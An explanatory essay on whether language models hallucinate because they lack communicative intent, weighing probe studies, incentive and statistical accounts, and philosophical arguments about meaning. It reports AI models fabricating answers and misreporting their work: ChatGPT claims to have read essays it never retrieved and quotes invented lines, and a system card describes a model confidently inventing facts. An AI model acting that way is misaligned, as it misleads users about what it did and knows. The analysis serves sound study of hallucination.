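# Do language models hallucinate because they continue text without knowing what they mean to say?

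## What the explanation claims and how it could be tested

Large language models, which are computer programs that generate text, sometimes produce false statements, called hallucinations, as fluently and confidently as true ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of first author Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek's model gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", from MIT in 2007. All three titles and years were wrong, but each title looks like that of a real dissertation in the right field, and a reader couldn't tell from the wording that the answer was false.

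One explanation of such errors is that a language model only continues text plausibly. On this view, nothing inside the model represents an intended message, whether the statement is true, or whether the conversation supports it, so the model produces an invented title as easily as a real one. Part of this explanation is a philosophical claim about meaning, but much of it concerns processes inside the network, which researchers can measure.

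### How a model produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software around the model picks one, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text w₁ … wₙ is therefore a product:

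P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A system with a detailed plan for its sentence and a system with none could both produce outputs that fit the formula. The formula therefore doesn't rule out a model having something in mind beyond the next word. As Kalai and colleagues point out, any probability distribution over whole texts determines such next-word probabilities, and a human speaker also produces one word at a time.

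The random pick does affect hallucination in one way, by hiding the model's uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues also asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The different answers suggest that the model spread its probability over many dates. Someone who asks only once sees one date and can't tell that the probability was spread out.

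Developers build these systems in two stages. First they adjust the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, until it predicts the next token well across a huge collection of text. The resulting base model will continue any text. Given an exam question, it may write an answer or another exam question. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations and on human preferences between answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training reinforces those that score well. An argument about pure text prediction applies directly only to base models, but most people use assistants that have been through both stages.

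### Hidden states, probes and steering

A language model turns incoming tokens into output probabilities through many layers of computation. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers for each token position, called the hidden state, which is often several thousand numbers long. If a model represents anything about a question before it starts to answer, the hidden states must contain some trace of it.

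A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's hidden states. To test whether those states indicate that the model is about to answer wrongly, a researcher runs it on a few thousand questions, saves the hidden state at the last token of each question, and labels each state by whether the model's answer was right. The researcher then fits a classifier, typically a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state with a cut-off, and tries it on new questions. If it does well, the hidden states contain the information in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it. The probe may also have picked up something that is only correlated with error, such as an obscure topic.

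Steering tests whether a model uses a particular direction in its hidden states. The researcher adds a vector along that direction while the model runs and observes how the output changes. If adding the vector makes the model decline questions it used to answer, and subtracting it makes the model answer questions it used to decline, then the direction influences whether the model answers.

*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) illustrates why both tools are necessary. It studies cases where a model responds to the literal content of a message and misses what the sender was trying to accomplish. Probes detected the sender's purpose in the hidden states of every model tested, several layers before the depth at which it affected the output. In three of the six models, the default reply still did not reflect it, and moving those models' hidden states along a closely related direction changed the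 behaviour. These results concern the user's purpose, and whether a model has a purpose of its own when it speaks is a separate question and harder to measure.

### What counts as a hallucination

The term "hallucination" comes from psychiatry, where it means a vivid perception without an external stimulus, and researchers have never agreed on what it means for language models. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviews 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences. Only 35% of them defined it as a confident or plausible error. Many counted hedged wrong answers, or even "I don't know", as hallucinations along with flat falsehoods. Kim and colleagues would distinguish expressions of doubt from flat falsehoods, because doubt gives the reader a reason to check.

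A hallucination, then, is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Abstention, which means declining to answer, is not one.

Confabulation is a narrower term than hallucination. Clinicians use it for false accounts that patients, often after brain damage, give to fill gaps in memory without meaning to deceive. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) borrows one form of this, provoked confabulation, in which a person answers a question despite not knowing the answer. In a language model, a confabulation is a hallucination that fills a gap in knowledge or input with invented detail, and the dissertation titles appear to be examples.

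Kim and colleagues test for this gap behaviourally by asking the same question in many paraphrases, with varied instructions and sampling settings. If any version produces the right answer, the model could access the knowledge, and they call the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two" even though they know the ark was Noah's. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, they call the error a confabulation. This label is provisional because an untried paraphrase might still produce the right answer. The test is sensible, though somewhat stricter than the clinical idea of confabulation, and it separates two kinds of failure that a single error rate would combine.

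Each of these definitions requires something to check the statement against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is shown a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who tests general knowledge would call it correct.

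Under their definition, an evaluator must explicitly specify a reference world model W, which determines what is true for the task; a view, which is the part of W that the model can see; and a conflict policy P, which determines which source takes priority when sources disagree. Each claim in an output is then true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. For a summary, W is the source document. For a question about the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, W is the historical record, and the model's view of it is empty, so it has to rely on its training. For an agent working in a web browser, W is the current page, and reporting a click on a "Submit" button that the page doesn't have is a hallucination. The user's request can also supply the reference, so a model that describes an attached photograph is wrong if the user attached nothing.

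There are two reasons not to adopt this definition in full. First, it counts only false claims, so it would exclude an unsupported detail whose truth is unknown. Second, Liu and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for errors in a model's internal picture of the world, and to exclude cases in which a model registers its own uncertainty but has learned to answer confidently anyway. Their formal condition cannot make this distinction because it covers only the claims in the output. Making the distinction would also settle by definition whether confident falsehoods come from a missing internal state or from one that goes unused, and that question needs evidence.

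### Three claims about what is missing

The explanation from plausible continuation combines several claims, and they can fail separately.

The intent claim is that a model has no internal state that determines what it means to say before it says it. A speaker with communicative intent has decided, before speaking, what to convey, to whom, and to what effect. In the dissertation case, the claim would be that the model had neither a title nor an aim of informing the questioner before it produced the words. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) states a moderate version of this position, in which language models have no direct access to the intentions behind communication and reflect them only indirectly, through texts that people wrote for their own purposes. This version is compatible with a model having learned something that works like an intention.

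The validity claim is that a model has no internal signal of whether its continuation is true or known to it. One argument for this claim comes from the training objective. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) notes that training aims at fluent continuation, not calibration (the agreement between a model's probabilities and how often its statements are true), so a false statement can receive a high probability. But this argument concerns output probabilities, and the hidden states might hold a better signal.

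According to the context claim, a model has no internal signal of whether anyone supplied the input it relies on. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes how this would lead to an error. A user asks for something that is not in the prompt, any retrieved document, or the model's stored knowledge. The model continues from general patterns and outputs the result as an answer, which the user accepts. The answer lacks grounding, meaning that it depends only on plausible wording. One direct test is to ask for a figure that a supplied document does not contain, and *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) includes questions of this kind.

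A model could have one of these states and lack another. For example, it might plan a whole sentence but have no signal that the sentence is false, or have a signal that a name is unfamiliar without having planned anything. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports such a split. A probe detected corrupted material in the context with near-perfect accuracy but did not predict whether the final answer would be wrong. So evidence against the context claim may not refute the validity claim.

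Even if all three claims were true, the explanation would still need evidence that the missing state causes the errors. This is far from obvious for intent, since a railway departure board shows correct times without meaning anything by them, and a person with a clear intention can sincerely state a falsehood. To support the causal claim, an experiment would have to supply the missing state, or something that serves the same function, and find fewer hallucinations.

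### Rival explanations

According to the unused-signal explanation, the relevant information is present inside the model but does not control its output. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 contains suggestive evidence. The company found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. It also used a tool that translates hidden states into short English descriptions, and the tool repeatedly described content as a fabrication while the model was inventing facts. The conversations in which this happened came from an earlier version of the model, and monitoring had already flagged them as concerning, so they cannot be used to estimate how common the pattern is. The tool's descriptions are also the output of a language model and may be mistaken.

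Sometimes a model fails to use a fact that it can state correctly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two candidate scientists, and separately asked for the two facts that decide the choice, one ruling out the wrong candidate and one fitting the right one. One Claude configuration gave both facts correctly for 76% of the questions but still chose wrongly on 19% of those. These wrong choices made up about 61% of all its errors, while lacking both facts accounted for at most 5.5% of them.

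The statistical explanation starts from facts that follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays, and if the training text mentions it once or never, a system that learns from that text cannot reproduce it reliably. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error rate for such facts, which holds whether or not the system has intentions. Rarity cannot account for every case, though. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials instead of 1, even though the word was in the question.

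The incentive explanation is that grading rewards guessing. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then scores p on average and abstaining scores zero, so a developer who trains for high scores trains the model to guess. If a wrong answer loses a point, the guess scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is better than abstaining only when p is above one half. Anthropic scored a test of closed-book knowledge this second way and found Opus 5 more accurate than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but also more prone to hallucinate. Anthropic reports a similar result for Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Neither result shows why abstention fell.

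These rival explanations are fairly compatible. Rare facts could explain why a base model errs, and grading could explain why post-training doesn't correct the errors or teach the model to use any internal warning of them. All of them can be true of a model that has no communicative intent. The sharp disagreement is over whether the relevant states are missing or are present but unused, and these two views lead to different predictions.

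| View | Hidden-state probes | Missing inputs | Training to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing states (validity and context claims) | Probes do no better than surface features of the question | Hidden states do not register the absence, and the model invents content | The model learns stock phrases and question types; little carries over to new kinds of unknown |
| Unused signal | Probes succeed even where the output is confident and wrong | Hidden states register the absence, and the model may invent content anyway | Modest training works and carries over, because the signal already exists |
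| Statistical | Probes may detect a rare subject but cannot recover a fact the model never learned | No special difficulty, since a missing file follows a learnable pattern | Fewer false answers, but no new knowledge |
| Incentive | No firm prediction; a signal may well be present | More invention where grading rewards any answer | Works while errors cost points; weakens if later training rewards guessing |

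The table has no row for the claim about intent because none of these methods tests it directly. A probe for truth or familiarity can succeed even in a model that does not plan what it will write.

Probe results also vary in strength, so the first column is harder to interpret than it looks. *DECK* (2026) examined questions that models cannot answer, such as those about events after their training. On GPT-4o, 13 of 15 methods that judge an answer from the output alone scored below 0.5 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes on the hidden states of another model scored 0.63, 0.61 and 0.47 at three different layers. A score of 0.63 means that the probe ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one 63 times in 100. That counts against the absolute form of the validity claim, but a signal this weak would be of little use for determining when a model should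 stop.

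## Philosophical arguments about intent, meaning and truth

Philosophers and linguists have made most of the case for the intent claim. They argue that a system trained only on text never acquires communicative intentions, and that without them its sentences have no meaning or no connection to truth. Critics dispute both points, which might not explain hallucination even if they were true.

### Learning meaning from text alone

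Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the best-known argument that text is not enough. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They distinguish form, which is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which links form to something outside language. They write meaning as a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

The relation M pairs each expression e with the communicative intents i that people can use it to evoke, and understanding an expression means getting from e to i. A second relation, C, links each expression to its conventional meaning s, which stays the same across occasions. Someone who says "It's cold in here" may want a window closed. The listener recovers the conventional meaning, a remark about temperature, and then works out the request from the situation and what the speaker probably wants.

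Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn how expressions relate to communicative intents or to conventional meanings, because text supplies only the expressions. They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and over time it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

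Small talk goes well because its purpose is mainly social. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to similar messages, and A may well accept the reply. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs to know how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't give a useful answer. In Bender and Koller's view, its earlier replies made sense only because A interpreted them.

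Bender and Koller make the same point with computer code. Suppose a model trains on all the well-formed Java programs on GitHub but never sees a program run. If someone then asks it to execute a program, it should fail, because the text of a program doesn't include what the program does. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify the output a piece of code should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning from these tests, but only if its developer has equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

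This concession weakens the argument. Ordinary text also contains plenty that resembles unit tests, such as questions followed by answers and instructions followed by reports of what happened. Whether a model can learn from such material without special equipment is an empirical question that a definition of form can't settle. Bender and Koller also argue that more text wouldn't help, because people constantly form new intents and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a system that finds general patterns can reply suitably to messages it has never encountered, without having memorised the replies.

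The argument is also limited to systems trained only on the form of text. Bender and Koller exempt systems that learn from data in which people have labelled how pieces of text relate in meaning, and post-training on human judgements plausibly goes beyond form too.

When Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Assistants now handle practical requests far better. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) cite the journalist Ezra Klein, who asked GPT-5 for a children's camp on two odd days and got almost a dozen real options. GPT-5 has been through post-training, so its success doesn't refute an argument about learning from text alone. But it does make the octopus a poor model of the assistants people use.

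### Whether words need a speaker's intention

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that the strings every language model produces have no meaning of their own, even if its replies are useful. They rely on two premises: words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and language models cannot have those intentions.

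Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with the ambiguous sentence "A bat is stuck in the window", which can be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Suppose Sita sees something in the window, mistakes it for the animal, and says the sentence. Everyone else can see that it is sports equipment and assumes she means that. If she did mean that, what she said is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge it false, which suggests that her intention determined the meaning even though every listener had good reason to understand her differently.

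Pronouns and comparisons raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either. "Malik is quite tall" may be true of a 130 cm boy if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but not if the comparison is with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to all words. The same string of letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages, so something must determine which conventions apply. They argue that the speaker's intention does this. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English.

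They don't require speakers to think about conventions while talking. An implicit intention is enough, and they say a speaker implicitly intends to assert something if her thought of it explains what she says.

They give several reasons why models lack even implicit intentions:

- The software that splits text into tokens looks for frequent character sequences, which often don't match units of meaning.
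- The token for "bat" has the same vector whether the text is about caves or cricket.
- The same kind of network can learn from protein data or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors marks them as language.
- Because the software picks tokens at random, a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question. A person choosing between wordings is choosing between ways to express one belief.

The point about "bat" holds only where the token enters the network. Later layers combine each token's vector with information from the surrounding text, so the hidden states for the two senses can differ. In Stone and Stojnić's example, training pushes the hidden states for some occurrences of "racket" towards predicting words such as "tennis" and "serve", and for others towards "din" and "banging". Stone and Stojnić cite two studies as evidence that networks separate word senses, but both examined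 BERT, which fills gaps in text and doesn't write replies. The studies therefore don't show that a chatbot settles on a sense before it produces the word. Experiments that look for a stored intended word test this more directly.

The argument from randomness is weaker. A model is likely to give inconsistent answers, such as DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Kalai's birthday, only when it spreads its probability across many possible answers. Inconsistency is therefore better evidence of what the model failed to learn than of whether it has intentions.

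Hattiangadi and Schoubye's definition also makes their second premise partly empirical. If a hidden state that represents the animal causes a model to write "bat", then the model meets at least part of their condition for an implicit intention. They would reply that a hidden state has endless possible interpretations and that nothing connects this state to animals. An experiment that manipulates the state can't answer this objection, because the objection is about what the state refers to.

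If model outputs are meaningless, their usefulness needs explaining. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare them to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell out an English sentence. A passer-by would automatically read the trail as English, in effect pretending that a competent speaker had written it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result ersatz meaning. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence containing the word "bats", the reader assumes that the word refers to the animal because only that reading is relevant, and may learn something true.

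### Meaning without intention

Other philosophers think that words can have meaning without such intentions. Many are externalists, who hold that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss an example from Mandelkern and Linzen. Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Peano until an unreliable web page tells her that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, since Gödel was the one who proved incompleteness. Her only belief about Peano is wrong, but she still refers to him because she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words in a model's training text also have a history of use, so the model's "Peano" refers to Peano.

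Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. To borrow a name's reference, a speaker must intend to use the name as others do, and they argue that a model can't intend this. They also object to Cappelen and Dever's theory that a system's word refers to the main cause of the information behind it. On that theory, if a famous boxer is the main source of the name "Muhammad" in the training text, a model that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer.

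Stone and Stojnić set out the dispute as three propositions that cannot all be true:

1. What chatbots output is meaningful.
2. It can be meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots don't have communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the idea that language models' output is meaningful. Cappelen and Dever, in later work, credit ChatGPT with beliefs, desires and intentions, and treat it as a full linguistic agent on a par with humans. Stone and Stojnić think chatbots produce meaningful language without intentions, because meaning doesn't depend on intentions even for people.

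Their main evidence is slips of the tongue. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae might say "rats" instead of "cats". The sentence is false and would lose a point in a quiz, even though the speaker didn't intend to say "rats". Similarly, a doctor might accidentally text a nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm", a message meant for the doctor's child. A nurse who then carries out a test can fairly claim to have followed instructions.

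Stone and Stojnić conclude that a word's identity depends on which item the speaker's language system selected, and that its meaning comes from the conventions attached to that item. This theory also gives the expected result for Sita's bat. Her statement was false because she selected the word for the animal, and the explanation doesn't require any further intention.

Stone and Stojnić also deny that a pronoun's reference depends on the speaker's intentions. In "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her", readers tend to take "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, even though it could sensibly refer to Thatcher. They explain this by a rule of English. When two clauses are parallel, a pronoun in object position refers to whoever was in object position in the first clause, whatever the speaker intended.

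Slips of the tongue don't fully establish Stone and Stojnić's conclusion that words can have meaning without any intention behind them. A person who says "rats" for "cats" still intends to speak English and to assert something, so the example shows only that meaning can depart from a particular intention. Stone and Stojnić also rely on an analogy with chess. A chess program's outputs count as moves because its designers built it to follow the rules, and nobody needs to show that the program intends to play. The analogy is persuasive for conventional meaning, which is all they claim. They leave open whether a chatbot itself means anything by its words.

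They also give their own reasons for doubting that chatbots have intentions. Training rewards a chatbot for text that raters like, and nothing guarantees that the chatbot will consistently favour text conveying one particular message. The ratings also come from people other than the current user, so they don't measure whether that user came to understand or believe anything.

### Representing an author's intentions

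Bender and Koller's argument assumes that text contains too little evidence of the intentions behind it. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model can infer some of those intentions because doing so helps it to predict text. In a simple model of how people write, an author has beliefs B and desires D, forms an intention I, and produces an utterance U. The probability of an utterance across all authors is then:

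p(U) = Σ p(B, D) × p(I | B, D) × p(U | I)

The sum runs over all combinations of beliefs, desires and intentions. A language model trains only on the utterances. But suppose it has to continue a partly written text c. By the ordinary rules of probability:

p(next word | c) = Σ p(next word | I, c) × p(I | c)

The last factor, p(I | c), is the probability that the author has intention I, given what the author has written so far. A model doesn't have to calculate this sum explicitly, but forming some representation of the author's state can help it predict the text. Andreas claims that existing models sometimes form partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations causally affect what the models write next.

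Andreas first tested both claims on an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believed a set of propositions A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed both sets, including their contradictions. Each article listed ten propositions that its author believed. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without labelling them by author type. A probe on the network's hidden state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for articles by authors who believed only A, 89% of its output fitted those authors' beliefs.

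In a second experiment, this time with real text, Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single number in the network's hidden state predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive, and fixing that number at its highest or lowest value controlled whether the network wrote praise or complaints. Expressing a favourable opinion is a communicative aim, though a very broad one.

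These results count against the view that a text predictor can't represent anything about an author's intentions, but they don't show that a model has intentions of its own. Andreas says that the encyclopedia network as a whole clearly isn't an agent with communicative intent, since it writes as one author in one sample and as another in the next. It also doesn't start with a commitment to any set of beliefs. Information about the supposed author comes in gradually as the network picks each word, whereas a person usually has a belief before choosing words for it.

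The experiments are also only distantly related to the dissertation question. A network that can represent three types of author, or praise and complaint, might still not represent a specific title before writing it. Both networks were small, used an older design than today's models, and had no post-training.

### Indifference to truth

Another argument is mainly about truth rather than meaning. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined "bullshit" as speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a visiting politician who says a town's people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do. According to Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, researchers at the University of Glasgow argued in 2024 that ChatGPT produces bullshit in this sense, because it merely predicts the next word from patterns in its training data.

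The Glasgow researchers distinguish hard bullshit, which is intended to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, from soft bullshit, which is not. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit whether or not ChatGPT has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has some, they come from its design, which is meant to produce convincing text rather than accurate text. The researchers are less certain that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit, which would require something like an intention to pass itself off as an ordinary conversation partner.

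Fisher thinks the comparison is broadly right but sees a problem with it. Stones on a beach that happen to spell "hi" have no attitude towards truth either, but they aren't bullshitting, because they aren't saying anything. If saying something requires intentions, a model without them isn't saying anything, so it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says. Fisher therefore defines mindless bullshitting without mentioning mental states, as producing a statement in response to a factual question "without having assessed that content for truth or falsity".

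On this definition, a model can stop bullshitting by checking its drafts against other sources or looking up the answer. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time the former British prime minister John Major fell into a pond. Fisher had no reason to think this had happened, but ChatGPT described Major soaked but smiling at a garden party in the summer of 1992. In November, its answer to the same prompt was that there was no record of such an incident. Fisher first took this as a sign that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers, but other users were still getting false accounts from similar prompts.

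Fisher's definition separates bullshitting from inaccuracy. A model that never checks its answers may still get most of them right, and one that checks against bad sources may give false answers without bullshitting. Fisher even allows that a system wouldn't be bullshitting if it assessed every answer and released only the false ones. The label therefore describes how a system produced an answer and can't be used to predict whether that answer is false.

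The definition also assumes that ordinary next-word prediction involves no assessment of truth, an empirical claim that Fisher qualifies with "as far as we know". Probes for truth test whether hidden states contain such an assessment. If one influenced the output, it would be unclear whether the model was still bullshitting.

The *Times Higher Education* article argues against the Glasgow position, drawing on its author's rebuttal in *Ethics and Information Technology*, which also published Fisher's reply. The article says that the charge misunderstands both the philosophy and the technology, and that Frankfurt's project was moral. If so, "bullshit" describes a fault in how a speaker treats the truth, without identifying a process in a network that makes one answer true and another false.

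### From missing intent to false statements

Suppose that the intent claim is true and that no model has an intention behind anything it writes. Then "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has no intention behind it, and neither do the invented dissertation titles. If N is the absence of intent and F is a false output, and N holds for every output, then:

P(F | N) = P(F)

Knowing that intent is absent therefore gives no information about which outputs are false. Some other factor must distinguish them.

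Stone and Stojnić analyse a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg sent ChatGPT links to her essays and asked for help choosing some to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT praised essays that it hadn't retrieved. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it replied that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines that she had never written. Later it said, correctly, that it had been unable to retrieve one of the essays. If ChatGPT had no intentions, it had none in either reply, so their absence can't explain why the first was false and the second partly true. The failure to retrieve the essays may better explain the invented quotations.

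A constant factor can contribute to an error that happens only sometimes. A car without brakes may do fine on a flat road and crash on a hill, and the missing brakes are still part of the reason for the crash. A defender of the explanation could say that missing intent, likewise, might do no harm when the likeliest words are true and cause errors when they aren't. But intent doesn't ensure that a statement is true, because honest speakers can be mistaken and liars intend to say false things. Bender and Koller themselves warn against confusing communicative intent with the truth about the world. Stopping a false answer would require a check on whether it is true, which is the subject of the validity claim.

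Stone and Stojnić imagine the same conversation coming from three sources: human workers or a demon with ordinary human intentions, a simple program that stitches together retrieved passages, and a neural network. The false statements are the same in each case, and adding intentions while changing nothing else would not have made the invented quotations in the conversation real.

A subtler defence relies on the intentions of the people who wrote the training text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a proposal from Lederman and Mahowald that model outputs have derived meaning, much as a photocopy of a book means what its author meant. Many people have intentionally asserted that Madrid is the capital of Spain, whereas presumably nobody ever asserted that Kalai's dissertation had any of the three invented titles. The true output and the false ones therefore differ in their link to human intentions.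 But that difference is a matter of whether the training text contained the fact and whether the model learned it. The statistical explanation already covers both, and it doesn't depend on the model's own intentions.

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that model outputs express no propositions (contents that can be true or false), then no output is strictly false, and by the usual definition no model ever hallucinates. Stone and Stojnić similarly argue that calling an output a hallucination presupposes that it has a meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still use the word "hallucination" for sentences that are false on their most natural interpretation. Researchers already grade answers on that interpretation, so experiments on hallucination can proceed whether or not outputs have meaning.

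Andreas's position suggests a version of the explanation that could distinguish some errors from correct outputs. If a model represents an author's state better in some texts than in others, the quality of that representation could help to predict mistakes. Andreas quotes a GPT-3 sample whose narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, then recalls that she always made it for them as a child. No author with coherent beliefs would write this, and Andreas attributes such errors to a failure to model communicative intent. The dissertation titles are a different kind of error, because each is a coherent answer that a model could have produced even if it accurately represented a confident, helpful author.

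## When a model treats its own words as evidence

If a model infers an author's state from the text so far, as Andreas proposes, it can be misled by the parts it wrote itself. People who state a date usually have a reason, so a model trained on their writing learns to treat a stated date as evidence about the facts. A date that the model generates at random enters the context in the same way, so the model can treat it as evidence too. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed mathematically that a model can draw false conclusions from its own output in this way, and called the error self-delusion. The problem can affect any system that learns by predicting what informed experts do and then has to act without their information.

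### The prize-or-frog problem

Ortega and colleagues use an example with two boxes to explain the problem. One box contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what the expert knew beforehand.

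Let Θ be the number of the box with the prize, A the box opened, and O the result, which is +1 for the prize and −1 for the frog. For the expert:

P(Θ = 1) = P(Θ = 2) = 1/2

P(A = a | Θ = θ) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise

P(O = +1 | Θ = θ, A = a) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise

As long as the expert chooses, the model predicts well. Before the choice it gives each box a probability of one half. If the expert then opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives:

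P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

The model therefore predicts the prize with certainty, P(O = +1 | A = 1) = 1, which is correct because this expert never opens the wrong box.

Now the model has to choose a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it imitates the expert by picking each box half the time. If it then puts its own choice into the same formula, the result is again certainty that the chosen box holds the prize, whichever box it picked. But because it picked at random, the box will hold the frog half the time.

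The correct calculation uses the do-operator, a notation from the theory of causation. The expression do(A = 1) means that something outside the usual process set A to 1. In *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difference between observing a value and setting it with a lawn sprinkler that a farmer uses more in some seasons than in others. Someone who sees that the sprinkler has been on for ten minutes learns something about the season, but someone who turns it on for that long learns only about its effects, such as how slippery the pavement gets. Mathematically, the do-operator deletes the factor that describes how a variable normally gets its value.

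For the boxes, that factor is P(A | Θ), the expert's habit of opening the right one. Without it, the choice is no longer evidence about the arrangement:

P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = P(Θ = 1) = 1/2

P(O = +1 | do(A = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

Looking inside the box would still answer the question, because a system can learn from the effects of its actions, though it can't learn merely from having taken them.

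Better prediction doesn't solve the problem. In the records, the expert finds the prize every time they open box 1, so a larger model or a longer set of records would still give a probability of 1. That probability is correct when the expert chooses the box, but not when the model does.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated repeated choices among five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert played the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model of this expert then played three runs of 20 rounds without knowing which machine was best. When the model treated its earlier choices as evidence, it played the same wrong machine in 19 of the 20 rounds of one run, even though it won only five times. In another run it mostly played a different wrong machine, and in the third it settled on the best one. When the model treated its choices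 as interventions, it tried several machines in all three runs and ended up mostly playing the best.

### From boxes to text

In a conversation, Θ stands for whatever authors knew or intended but didn't write down. Suppose a user writes x₁, the model writes x₂ and the user replies with x₃. A model that treats all three alike as an author's words arrives at:

P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂) × P(x₂ | θ, x₁) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(θ)

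The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The correct version leaves out the factor for the model's own words:

P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(θ)

DeepSeek-V3 once gave Kalai's birthday as 3 July. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that all 365 dates are equally likely and that authors who state a birthday get it right 95% of the time. A reader who finds "3 July" in such an author's text should be 95% sure of it. If a model picked the date at random, the date has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right. But a model that treats its own "3 July" as an author's statement will continue as if the date were 95% likely to be right. Asked for Kalai's star sign, it would answer Cancer, although the real birthday is in autumn. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a model guesses that someone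 called Maxwell wrote a research paper and then treats this as a fact. Neither example shows that a real model works this way.

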